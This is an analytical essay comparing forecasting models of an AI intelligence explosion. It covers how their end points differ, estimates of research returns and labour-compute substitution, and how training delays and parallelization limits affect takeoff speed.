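
The end points in the table fall into five kinds:

1. A share of tasks, as in Davidson's model and GATE. The share depends on a list of tasks, and Davidson points out that the economy has no fixed list because new tasks keep appearing.
2. A position relative to human experts. Both of the AI Futures Project's models end this way.
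3. A multiple of research speed, such as the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation.
4. An amount of progress, in years at the recent pace or in OOMs of effective compute. The software-only simulation counts progress in this way.
5. Economic growth or a singularity, as in the economists' models.

Two similar-sounding end points differ in how much hardware they require. Davidson's 100% milestone requires enough for AI to replace everyone who does cognitive work. The AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI must be capable of 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but it only has to be able to do any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. A chip shortage could therefore delay Davidson's milestone for years after AI had reached the other one.

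Converting one kind of end point into another requires a point where both measures have known values, a conversion rate between them, and evidence that the rate holds beyond that point. The evidence is the hardest to find, because superintelligence is outside the range where anyone can compare AI with people.

### From orders of magnitude to distance above experts

In June 2025, Greenblatt estimated how effective compute relates to human ability in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute could provide three times as many copies of an AI, each 1.25 times as fast and ranked 20 times higher within a profession (for example, 50th best instead of 1,000th). In the version he prefers, quality improves by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability.

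The AI Futures Project also uses standard deviations to define "twice as far above", so it is possible to estimate how many OOMs separate the best human from ASI:

1. In a profession of two million people, the best is about 5 standard deviations above the median.
2. An ASI must be twice that distance above the best, or another 10 standard deviations.
3. At 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, this takes about 8.3 OOMs.

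Greenblatt's median estimate is that AI would gain about 6 OOMs in the first year after AI research is fully automated. By his conversion, it would then be about 6 standard deviations above the best humans in most fields, well short of ASI. It would probably count as a superintelligent AI researcher, because that threshold is set relative to one company's staff. He puts the median employee about 3 standard deviations below the best few, so the threshold is 6 standard deviations above the best.

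Yet he expects AI at this stage to do the work of four billion people, better than any of them could, and to outcompete the whole world at cognitive tasks. Much of what people fear or hope for from superintelligence could therefore happen before a model's ASI date.

The exchange rate is a guess, and Greenblatt says it has "huge error bars". He bases it partly on exams, where GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations, depending on the exam, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. Comparing brain size with IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. At 1 standard deviation per OOM, ASI is 10 OOMs beyond the best human, and at 4 it is only 2.5 OOMs beyond.

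The word "twice" is also ambiguous, because the distance could be measured in rank rather than standard deviations. Going from the median to the best of two million people is a millionfold improvement in rank, so going twice that distance beyond the best human is a further trillionfold improvement. In a normal distribution, that is about 4 standard deviations above the best human rather than 10. At 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, this version of ASI is 3.3 OOMs away instead of 8.3. At Greenblatt's other rate, a factor of 20 in rank per OOM, the same step takes 9.2 OOMs, but he thinks that rate makes progress above the human range too slow.

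### From a progress multiplier to years of progress

A progress multiplier measures the speed of research, so the obvious way to convert it into years of progress is to multiply it by how long it lasts. If AI makes software research 25 times as fast for a month, a company gets 25 months of human-only research done. Software has supplied roughly half of recent AI progress, so this would count as about one year of overall progress.

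This method fails over a whole takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans alone would need 4, 19 and 95 years to cross the three gaps between a superhuman coder and superintelligence. Halving the 118-year total gives 59 years of overall progress. In a rough comparison, Davidson and Houlden put the same distance at about 10 years, and no run of their simulation can exceed 16.

The mismatch arises mainly because a human-only year is a poor substitute for a recent calendar year. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a fixed number of researchers with fixed hardware, for whom each discovery is harder than the last. In recent years, developers have hired more people and bought many more chips.

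Counting doublings of research instead of years allows for the growing difficulty:

1. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's rough estimate, the field will have done about 11 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace when the superhuman coder arrives.
2. Adding 118 years brings the total to 129, which is about three and a half doublings.
3. In the software-only simulation, each doubling of research initially produces 1.2 doublings of software at the median, so software doubles about four times.
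4. Eight doublings make a year of overall progress in that simulation, so the whole distance is worth about half a year.

Estimates of half a year, 10 years and 59 years for the same distance are too far apart to be useful. Narrowing them would require knowing how much ability each doubling of research provides, which is one of the main things the models differ on.

Greenblatt suggests a way to avoid the problem once AI has passed through the human range. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers. Another five years of progress at the same pace would carry it 2.5 such gaps beyond them, more than the two gaps required for a superintelligent AI researcher. But suppose AI crosses the gap in one year, with progress already three times as fast. The gap then represents three years of progress at the old pace, so five more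 years at that pace would cover only 1.7 gaps, short of the two required. The method needs a reliable estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research, and it assumes that the trend continues above the human range.

### Infinity on one scale and 100% on another

These conversions are difficult partly because capability has no agreed scale, as Ord argued in August 2026. First, researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Some would measure what an AI can do, while others, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, would measure how efficiently it learns to do new things. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still need a way to assign numbers to them.

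Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating system. Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, so those odds have grown exponentially. Progress in AI generally could likewise accelerate on one reasonable scale and slow down on another, so a doubling ratio below 1 is partly a result of the chosen scale.

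Whether progress reaches infinity in finite time depends less on the scale used to measure it. If a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm, and both reach infinity on the same date. But a measure with a maximum can't reach infinity, even when a related measure does. Ord compares the average time an AI works between mistakes with the percentage of tasks it gets right. If the risk of a mistake is constant, an AI that averages 10 hours between mistakes completes a one-hour task without error about 90% of the time. At 100 hours the figure is 99%, and at 1,000 hours it is 99.9%. When the time between mistakes becomes infinite, the success rate reaches only 100%.

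METR's time horizon has a similar problem. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer tasks in the test, however long they were, but it could still be worse than people at learning on the job or at original thought.

Ord applies the point to effective compute too. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. In fields where nobody can score answers reliably, AI might stop improving however much computation it had. A singularity in software efficiency therefore wouldn't guarantee that AI had surpassed people in every field, and superintelligence could arrive later.

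Ord argues only that AI could become infinitely efficient while remaining worse than people at some things, not that it will. Even so, this possibility weakens any conversion from efficiency to general ability, including Greenblatt's. An explosion might also stop early because of missing training data, the limits of neural networks or flaws in the AI that started it, and Ord adds that different explosions could stop at different levels. A model that ends at a tenfold research pace could therefore reach its end point in a world where ASI never arrives.

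### When the end point matters

The effect of uncertainty about where superintelligence lies depends heavily on whether progress accelerates. The table illustrates this, assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, hardware is fixed and software has no ceiling. It leaves out the time needed to train new systems.

| Improvement in software | Doubling ratio 0.76 | Doubling ratio 1.0 | Doubling ratio 1.2 |
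|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (3 OOMs) | 17.5 months | 3.8 years | 9.7 years |
| 20 doublings (6 OOMs) | 18.67 months | 7.5 years | 70 years |
| 33 doublings (10 OOMs) | 18.75 months | 12.4 years | Over 700 years |

Moving the end point ten million times further away adds little more than a month at a ratio of 0.76, but centuries at 1.2. The ambiguity in "twice as far above" also matters much more at the higher ratio. Moving ASI from 3.3 to 8.3 OOMs away adds less than a month at 0.76, but at 1.2 it lengthens the wait from about 12 years to about 280.

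Neither extreme is a forecast. In the slow case, a developer would buy more chips long before 700 years had passed. In the fast case, the last 13 doublings take about two days in total, far less than it takes to train and test a new system. The illustration helps explain why people who expect acceleration rarely argue about the exact definition of superintelligence. For those who expect each doubling to take longer than the last, the definition can matter more than any other choice.

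Unlike the end point, the start point matters more when doublings speed up than when they slow down. If each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, starting two doublings later removes 7.9 of the 17.5 months needed for ten doublings, or 45%. If each takes 1.2 times as long, starting two doublings later removes only 8%.

### Moving the start within one model

In the AI 2027 forecast, the length of the takeoff depends heavily on the start point. The median date for ASI is April 2028. That is 13 months after the superhuman coder, nine months after the superhuman AI researcher (July 2027), which can do the whole research job, and five months after the superintelligent AI researcher.

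Subtracting median dates only approximates the median gap, because the median of the differences can differ from the difference between the medians. Adding the medians for the separate gaps gives a takeoff of about nine months from the superhuman coder and about five and a half months from the superhuman AI researcher. With either method, starting from automated research instead of automated coding shortens the takeoff by 30% to 40%.

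The models also define "full automation of AI research" differently. Greenblatt counts research as fully automated if removing all but five or ten people from a company would slow progress by less than 5%. The AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher must match the best researcher's taste using 1% of the company's computing power. A takeoff that begins with 900 times the human labour, as in the software-only simulation, should start much faster than one that begins when AI can only just replace the staff, even if both models make the same assumptions about what happens next.

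### Which durations can be compared

The most reliable comparison is between the AI Futures Project's two models, over the interval from the superhuman coder to ASI. The same people chose nearly the same milestones for both, although the stock of hardware grows only in the newer model.

AI 2027 and the software-only simulation are more loosely comparable. Both start from similar systems and leave out new hardware, but the comparison is only as reliable as the guess about how many years of progress separate automated research from superintelligence.

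Davidson's model and GATE are easier to compare by effective compute than by time. Going from automating 20% of tasks to 100% takes 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute in Davidson's best guess and about 5.2 in GATE's default curve, which also covers physical work. Comparing Davidson's three years with GATE's ten would mix this difference with others, including GATE's earlier start and its planner, who invests with perfect knowledge of the future.

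Davidson's three years and AI 2027's 13 months measure different intervals, and only the second ends at superintelligence. They also can't be added, because AI will probably master coding before it can do every other cognitive task, so the intervals overlap. Davidson's separate estimate of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence is a better match for AI 2027. It starts later than the superhuman coder and defines superintelligence more vaguely, but it is close to the five to nine months AI 2027 gives for the later part of its takeoff.

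Both growth models end at infinite income, but they start at different growth rates, which explains much of the gap between 6 and 40 years. Comparing either figure with a time to ASI is even less sound, because AI could surpass every human expert decades before income explodes.

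## The assumptions that separate fast results from slow ones

The models' results range from months to decades, partly because they use different start and end points and partly because they make different assumptions about how research works. The table compares them on five assumptions: how much faster research goes at the start of the timed period, the returns to research (r), whether compute grows, which feedback loops the model includes, and how easily AI labour replaces other inputs.

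| Model | Speed-up at the start | Returns, r | Compute | Feedback loops | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model | About 1.8 times | 1.25 for software | Grows | Software, chip design, rising spending on chips | 0.67 between tasks |
| GATE | None, because research depends on money | 0.44 or 1.25, depending on the source | Grows, at steeply rising cost | Software, chip design, chip production, wider economy | 0.61 between tasks |
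| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | 5 times | About 4, falling to 1.6 | Fixed | Software | None set; better taste makes up for scarce compute |
| AI Futures Model | Calculated in each run | 0.79 for research taste alone | Grows | Software | Slightly below 1 between labour and compute |
| Software-only simulation | 8 times (2 to 32) | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6), falling to 0 | Fixed | Software | 1 between labour and compute |
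| Software-only calculation | None | 1.39 | Fixed | Software | None; ignores limits on compute |
| Linked research sectors | AI does all software research | 1 for software, 5 for chips, 0.3 for general research | Grows | Software, chip design, general research, wider economy | 1 between AI and human labour |
| Weak links | None | About 0.3 for general research | Not separate from other machines | Wider economy | 0.3 between tasks |

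The values of r are only loosely comparable because the AI Futures Project's two models measure doublings of AI's contribution to research, while Davidson's 1.25 covers all research spending.

The last column mixes two kinds of substitution. An elasticity between tasks measures how well AI can make up for a shortage of people in the work they still do. An elasticity between labour and compute measures how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, so it still matters after AI has replaced every researcher. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) gives bottlenecks similar importance. In its model, how far AI speeds up a field depends on the strength of the bottlenecks, the share of research tasks AI performs and its productivity at those tasks.

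### Estimates of r from past research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* that this estimate can be far off. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each new version improves its play. From 2013 to 2024, its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the research equation to all 255 data points gives 0.83, about a third as much.

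For other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured research effort by counting the people who had written relevant papers. They started with a very wide range of possible values for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it using only that average rate.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
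| Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 90% interval 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.58 | 90% interval 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 90% interval 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.08 | 90% interval 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it is based on little data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho inferred the rate of progress from Moore's law and one paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

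Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to chess because it has the best data, and calls the result, 0.83, weak evidence against an explosion. But the paper measures effort in chess by the number of tests, so this estimate doesn't isolate the returns to labour. The input measure is also a problem outside chess. When Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reanalysed a well-known dataset on the whole US economy, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

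Ho and Whitfill applied the same method in 2025 to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues report the three 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the interval for language models, the field closest to the question, lies entirely above 1. On these figures, accelerating progress is more likely than not if labour is what counts, but it is far from established.

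### Why the estimates may be too high or too low

Developers' compute grew quickly while their research staffs were growing. If the extra compute produced some of the software progress, an estimate that counts only researchers overstates their contribution, and its value of r is too high for a scenario with fixed hardware.

A second estimate by Ho and Whitfill suggests how large this bias is. It uses OpenAI's continuous annual growth rates since late 2022, which are about 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for spending on compute and 1.1 for software efficiency. Dividing 1.1 by the growth in staff alone gives an r of 1.3. If compute counts for two thirds of research input, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending, total input grew at 1.15 and r falls to about 0.96, below the threshold.

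Some improvements also bring large gains only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from scaling up a handful of such changes, and most software progress may be better data. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and build a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, which makes a software-only singularity impossible by construction.

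Other omissions lower estimates of r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as further training and better tools. AI companies also use ideas from universities, where the number of researchers and the amount of compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academic work would lower the measured growth of research effort and so raise the estimate of r.

No one has measured whether these biases cancel out. The upward bias from compute seems more important for a software-only explosion, because compute is the input that such an explosion would hold fixed.

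### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats three uses of compute as separate possible bottlenecks: running experiments, running AI researchers and training the final model. Compute for experiments has received the most attention.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what a software-only explosion requires once AI can replace human researchers. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute:

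- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research input must be above 1. With Ho and Whitfill's share of one third, r would have to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. A fixed human staff could then produce an explosion too, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute in published training runs. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

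This method gives a σ of 2.58. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. On this evidence, labour and compute are good substitutes.

In their second version, Whitfill and Wu replace raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run, because researchers may learn little from small tests. Training runs have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that staff can't replace them. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

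We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Using one ratio also means assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments is constant, in the version meant to test how much that number matters. The first version is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar.

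The disagreement therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports research suggesting that they do, because the algorithms that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and might learn to do it better. A single improvement of that kind would not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions; AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. If experiments a thousandth of the full size were good enough, a company could run a thousand times as many, but the number would still be fixed.

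Forethought argues that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. This helps if experiments can keep using systems as capable as today's, but not if they have to use frontier systems, because the same algorithms make those proportionally more capable.

A σ below 1 doesn't necessarily make progress slow. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula with σ at about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up today's software progress by at most about 30 times. A commenter on the post objected that the ratio of labour to compute has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. The author found this convincing for raw compute, but less convincing for experiments of nearly frontier size.

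### One baseline, changed one assumption at a time

A single equation can show how much each assumption matters. Suppose the growth rate of software is:

k × H^λ × S^(λs − β)

S is software efficiency, H is the stock of hardware and k is a constant. More hardware increases the number of AI researchers and experiments in the same proportion. The new term, s, is labour's share of research input. It is 1 if labour can freely replace compute, one third if σ is 1 and Ho and Whitfill's share is right, and 0 if labour can't replace compute at all.

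The baseline is Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, with fixed hardware, λ = 1.40, β = 1.01, s = 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Some slower cases never reach that calculation's end point of ten times today's pace, so the table instead gives the time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement in software. In the rows that change r, β stays at 1.01 and λ changes to match. All durations start when AI takes over AI research and exclude the time needed to train and test new systems.

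| Change to the baseline | Hardware fixed | Hardware doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1.39) | 18 months | 11 months |
| Research eight times as fast from the first day | 2 months | 2 months |
| r = 1.9 | 10 months | 7 months |
| r = 1.2 | 26 months | 15 months |
| r = 0.83, as in chess | 7 years | 2.8 years |
| σ = 1, with compute two thirds of research input | 35 years | 3.7 years |
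| Labour can't replace compute at all | About 400 years | 6 years |

With hardware fixed, moving from the lowest to the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r changes the duration by a factor of less than three. Changing the assumption about how well labour replaces compute lengthens it from 18 months to decades or centuries. Most debate about software explosions has focused on r, but the substitutability of labour for compute is less certain and affects the duration more.

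Hardware growth makes these differences much smaller. It shortens the baseline by seven months and the σ = 1 case by more than thirty years, so the 35- and 400-year figures aren't realistic forecasts.

The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, though. The λ of 1.40 is high, and it multiplies the benefit of every additional chip. The 6 years in the last row also depend on experiments staying the same size. If experiments have to grow with the largest training run, and the developer divides its new chips between research and training as before, it can't run more experiments. Software progress would then be as slow as with fixed hardware, and AI would improve mainly through larger training runs.

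The eightfold speed-up shortens the baseline more than any plausible change in r would. Davidson and Houlden already allow for scarce compute in their estimates of both r and the speed-up, so adding another compute penalty to their model would count part of that scarcity's effect twice.

### Where the models agree and where they part

If AI does all AI research, r stays above 1 and compute doesn't hold research back, progress accelerates in every model here except GATE, which can't represent those conditions. The weak-link economists accept that growth explodes once machines can do every task, and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ leads to the same condition on r as Chan and colleagues' derivation. There is more agreement that progress would accelerate than on how long it would take to reach superintelligence.

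The models differ on whether the conditions hold. AI 2027 and the software-only models start at or near full automation, while in the weak-link models people keep doing some essential work for decades. Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate after the initial speed-up, whereas in the AI Futures Model's median case it slows if only taste improves. On compute, Davidson and Houlden expect an explosion to last for at least several orders of magnitude of software progress. They cite Erdil and Barnett (2025) as doubting that it would last for more than one order of magnitude.

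Better data could narrow some of this disagreement. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed one-third ratio with real figures. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test bears most directly on the two values of σ, but it needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

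## Delays and serial work: how fast the research cycle can turn

In the equations behind the fastest results, an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a developer has to design a better AI, train it, test it and deploy it before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether progress can reach a singularity.

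### When a singularity is possible

Suppose every cycle takes three months. Any stretch of time then contains a finite number of cycles, and each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are. Even if every cycle squared the quality of AI, growth would be very fast, but quality would never become infinite. The same applies if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

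Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Generation times shrink to zero so quickly that infinitely many cycles take a finite total time.
2. The gains from all the cycles add up to more than any finite limit.

A singularity requires research cycles to shrink fast enough that their total length is finite. If the first cycle takes 12 months, the second 12/2, the third 12/3 and so on, a hundred cycles take about five years and ten thousand take almost ten. The cycles shrink toward zero, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity. The condition on gains is much easier to meet, because gains can get smaller from one cycle to the next as long as their sum has no limit. But huge gains can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly.

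Ord illustrates the point with a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, computers double in speed after two years. AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The table compares this sequence with one in which no cycle can take less than three months.

| Cycle | Halving cycles: length (total elapsed), months | Three-month minimum: length (total elapsed), months |
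|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 (24) | 24 (24) |
| 2nd | 12 (36) | 12 (36) |
| 3rd | 6 (42) | 6 (42) |
| 4th | 3 (45) | 3 (45) |
| 5th | 1.5 (46.5) | 3 (48) |
| 10th | 0.05 (47.95) | 3 (63) |
| 20th | 0.00005 (48.0) | 3 (93) |

If each cycle takes half as long as the last, the singularity comes after four years, but the twentieth cycle lasts only about two minutes, which is far too short to design and make chips. With the minimum cycle time, there is no singularity, but computers eventually improve 16-fold a year, up from about 41% a year at the start.

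A shrinking doubling time, or a doubling ratio below 1, therefore shows that progress is accelerating, but a singularity also requires the research cycles themselves to get shorter. If each three-month cycle brings more doublings than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued.

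### A faster exponential

Ord estimates that feedback loops in AI research range from as little as seconds for improving the software around a model, to months for improving the main training process, to decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. The longer loops can get faster, but he thinks each will eventually reach a minimum length.

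If so, and if each cycle improves AI by a roughly constant percentage, he expects an explosion to go through several phases. First, AI takes over more of the research and cycles shorten, so the growth rate climbs. Once cycles reach their minimum length, progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than human researchers sustained. Later, AI approaches some limit and its improvement levels off.

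The constant percentage is an assumption, and Ord accepts that other patterns are possible. If the gains per cycle keep growing, progress continues to accelerate after the cycles have stopped shrinking. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) works out one such case by adding a fixed delay to the research equation, so that AI labour at any moment depends on how good the software was a fixed time earlier. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity. But with a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would become a millionfold improvement in about 6.4 months.

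### Training each new model from scratch

The most familiar delay is the time it takes to train a model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, estimates that a frontier training run takes about three months. It concludes that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not block it.

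A developer usually uses more efficient training to get a more capable AI from the same amount of computation. If efficiency doubles, the developer can instead train an equally capable AI with half the computation, in half the time. In the note's median case, software has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training time also has to halve, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive case, where a single doubling of software would double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two doublings.

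Chan and colleagues' figures, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, lie between these cases. They imply that the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software without retraining, or 3.6 with it. With retraining, ten doublings would take about 22 months instead of 17.5, and the developer would use nearly three of the ten doublings to speed up training.

Forethought also simulates a developer that has just trained AGI. The developer uses half its computing power to keep retraining the AGI and the other half to find better algorithms. Software efficiency doubles about once a month at first, roughly ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the simulation.

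| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 100 days | First training run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, rather than 20% longer. In the simple argument, developers shorten their training runs gradually as AI takes over more of the research, so the runs are already brief when the explosion begins. The simulation starts with full automation and a long training run. Retraining therefore causes the most delay if automation arrives suddenly. Forethought thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or developers find large improvements that don't require a new run.

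The main way around training delays is to improve an AI that is already at work, through better prompts, better tools, cheaper ways of running the model and perhaps fine-tuning (a short round of extra training). Developers can also continue research while the next model trains. It is unclear how far improvements to an existing model can go, and Ord's doubts about the shortest loops apply here too.

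The simulated dates are also too early in one respect, because software reaches infinity in equations that set no minimum time for retraining. If retraining takes any minimum time, Ord's result rules out reaching infinity, and the later part of the explosion takes longer than the table indicates.

### Dividing the work

A developer with millions of AI researchers could try to shorten the cycle by running more of the work in parallel. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI) that this helps only up to a point. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

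Most growth models use λ to represent diminishing returns to extra researchers. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, a million times as much labour would make research about 60 times as fast. But these models set no upper limit on research speed, which Trammell finds implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process several times.

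Trammell sees two obstacles in AI research. The first, which is separate from the shortage of experiment compute, is that some steps in experiments and training runs have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single one finish sooner. The second is that researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's work and learn from one another's results. AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share everything they find. He expects this to produce a large but limited one-time gain.

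He calls whatever raises the ceiling "parallelization technology". It includes systems for coordinating teams of AI agents and simulators that let engineers test many designs at once. Research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together, which gives three cases:

1. If the technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard models are right.
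2. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
3. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing continued acceleration.

Past growth rates can't distinguish between these cases. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to use them, so the ceiling has rarely mattered and has had little effect on the data. In his model, a low historical estimate of r is still evidence against an explosion, but a high estimate is no longer enough to predict one and is even less useful for predicting when one would happen.

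As a rough calculation, suppose the ceiling limits research from the first day, and each doubling of software raises it by a fixed number of doublings. With Chan and colleagues' figures, progress accelerates only if that number is above 0.72, which is 1/r. If the number is 1, ten doublings of software take 17.5 months, as before. They take about 27 months at 0.85 and 45 at 0.72. Nobody knows the real number. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents stop helping and see whether better coordination tools move that point.

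The ceiling applies to the number of researchers, so better researchers could get round it. Trammell mentions improved research taste and greater variety among AI researchers as possibilities. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. His argument therefore applies more to the software-only models, which treat progress largely as growth in the workforce, than to the AI Futures Model.

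### The element of chance

Discoveries also arrive at irregular times. Li and colleagues model progress as separate, random improvements rather than a smooth process, with each improvement likely to make the next arrive sooner. If each one doubles software quality, their model with Chan and colleagues' inputs reaches the singularity after 19 months on average, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months.

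Their most useful result is that the relative uncertainty about the time remaining never shrinks. When the expected wait for the next doubling has fallen to one month, the time remaining averages 4.2 months, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 months. That range is as wide relative to the average as it was at the start. The proof is sound, and it works because each improvement speeds up everything that follows by the same factor, so the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole.

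But the result assumes that the forecaster knows λ, β and the size of a typical improvement. If each improvement is only 1%, the initial range narrows to between 15.5 and 17.9 months, and no data show which size is realistic. Uncertainty about r matters more. Li and colleagues draw r from a distribution that matches one published estimate and keep only the cases where r is above 1. Ignoring the randomness of discoveries, they find a median wait of about 17 months, but 15% of cases take more than five years.

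They also calculate how early an ideal observer could distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% risk of error, assuming the observer knows the starting pace and exactly what acceleration would look like. If each improvement doubles software, the observer needs to see nine improvements, which leaves less than two months on average before the singularity. All these dates come from a version of the model with no delay, and adding a fixed delay removes the singularity.

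### What a minimum cycle does to a fast takeoff

Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation shows how much a minimum length for the research cycle could matter. The table gives the total time in months under different assumptions. In two columns, each cycle can bring at most one doubling of software. In the last column, a cycle can bring any gain, but the AI workforce doesn't improve during the cycle.

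| Improvement in software | No minimum | One month or more per doubling | Three months or more per doubling | Three-month cycles, any gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (3 OOMs) | 17.5 | 19 | 32 | 30 |
| 20 doublings (6 OOMs) | 18.7 | 29 | 62 | 39 |
| 33 doublings (10 OOMs) | 18.8 | 42 | 101 | 45 |

A one-month minimum adds less than two months to the first ten doublings, while a three-month minimum adds more than a year. The effect is much larger for a distant end point, because the equation without a minimum puts most of the progress in the last few weeks. The times in the final column are probably too short, because its fifteenth cycle contains 11 doublings, and Trammell's ceiling makes it doubtful that any workforce could do so much research in three months.

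In the AI 2027 forecast, the median times for the three gaps add up to about nine months. A minimum of three months per gap, to allow for a single training run, would raise that sum by only about one month, but it would rule out the fastest results.

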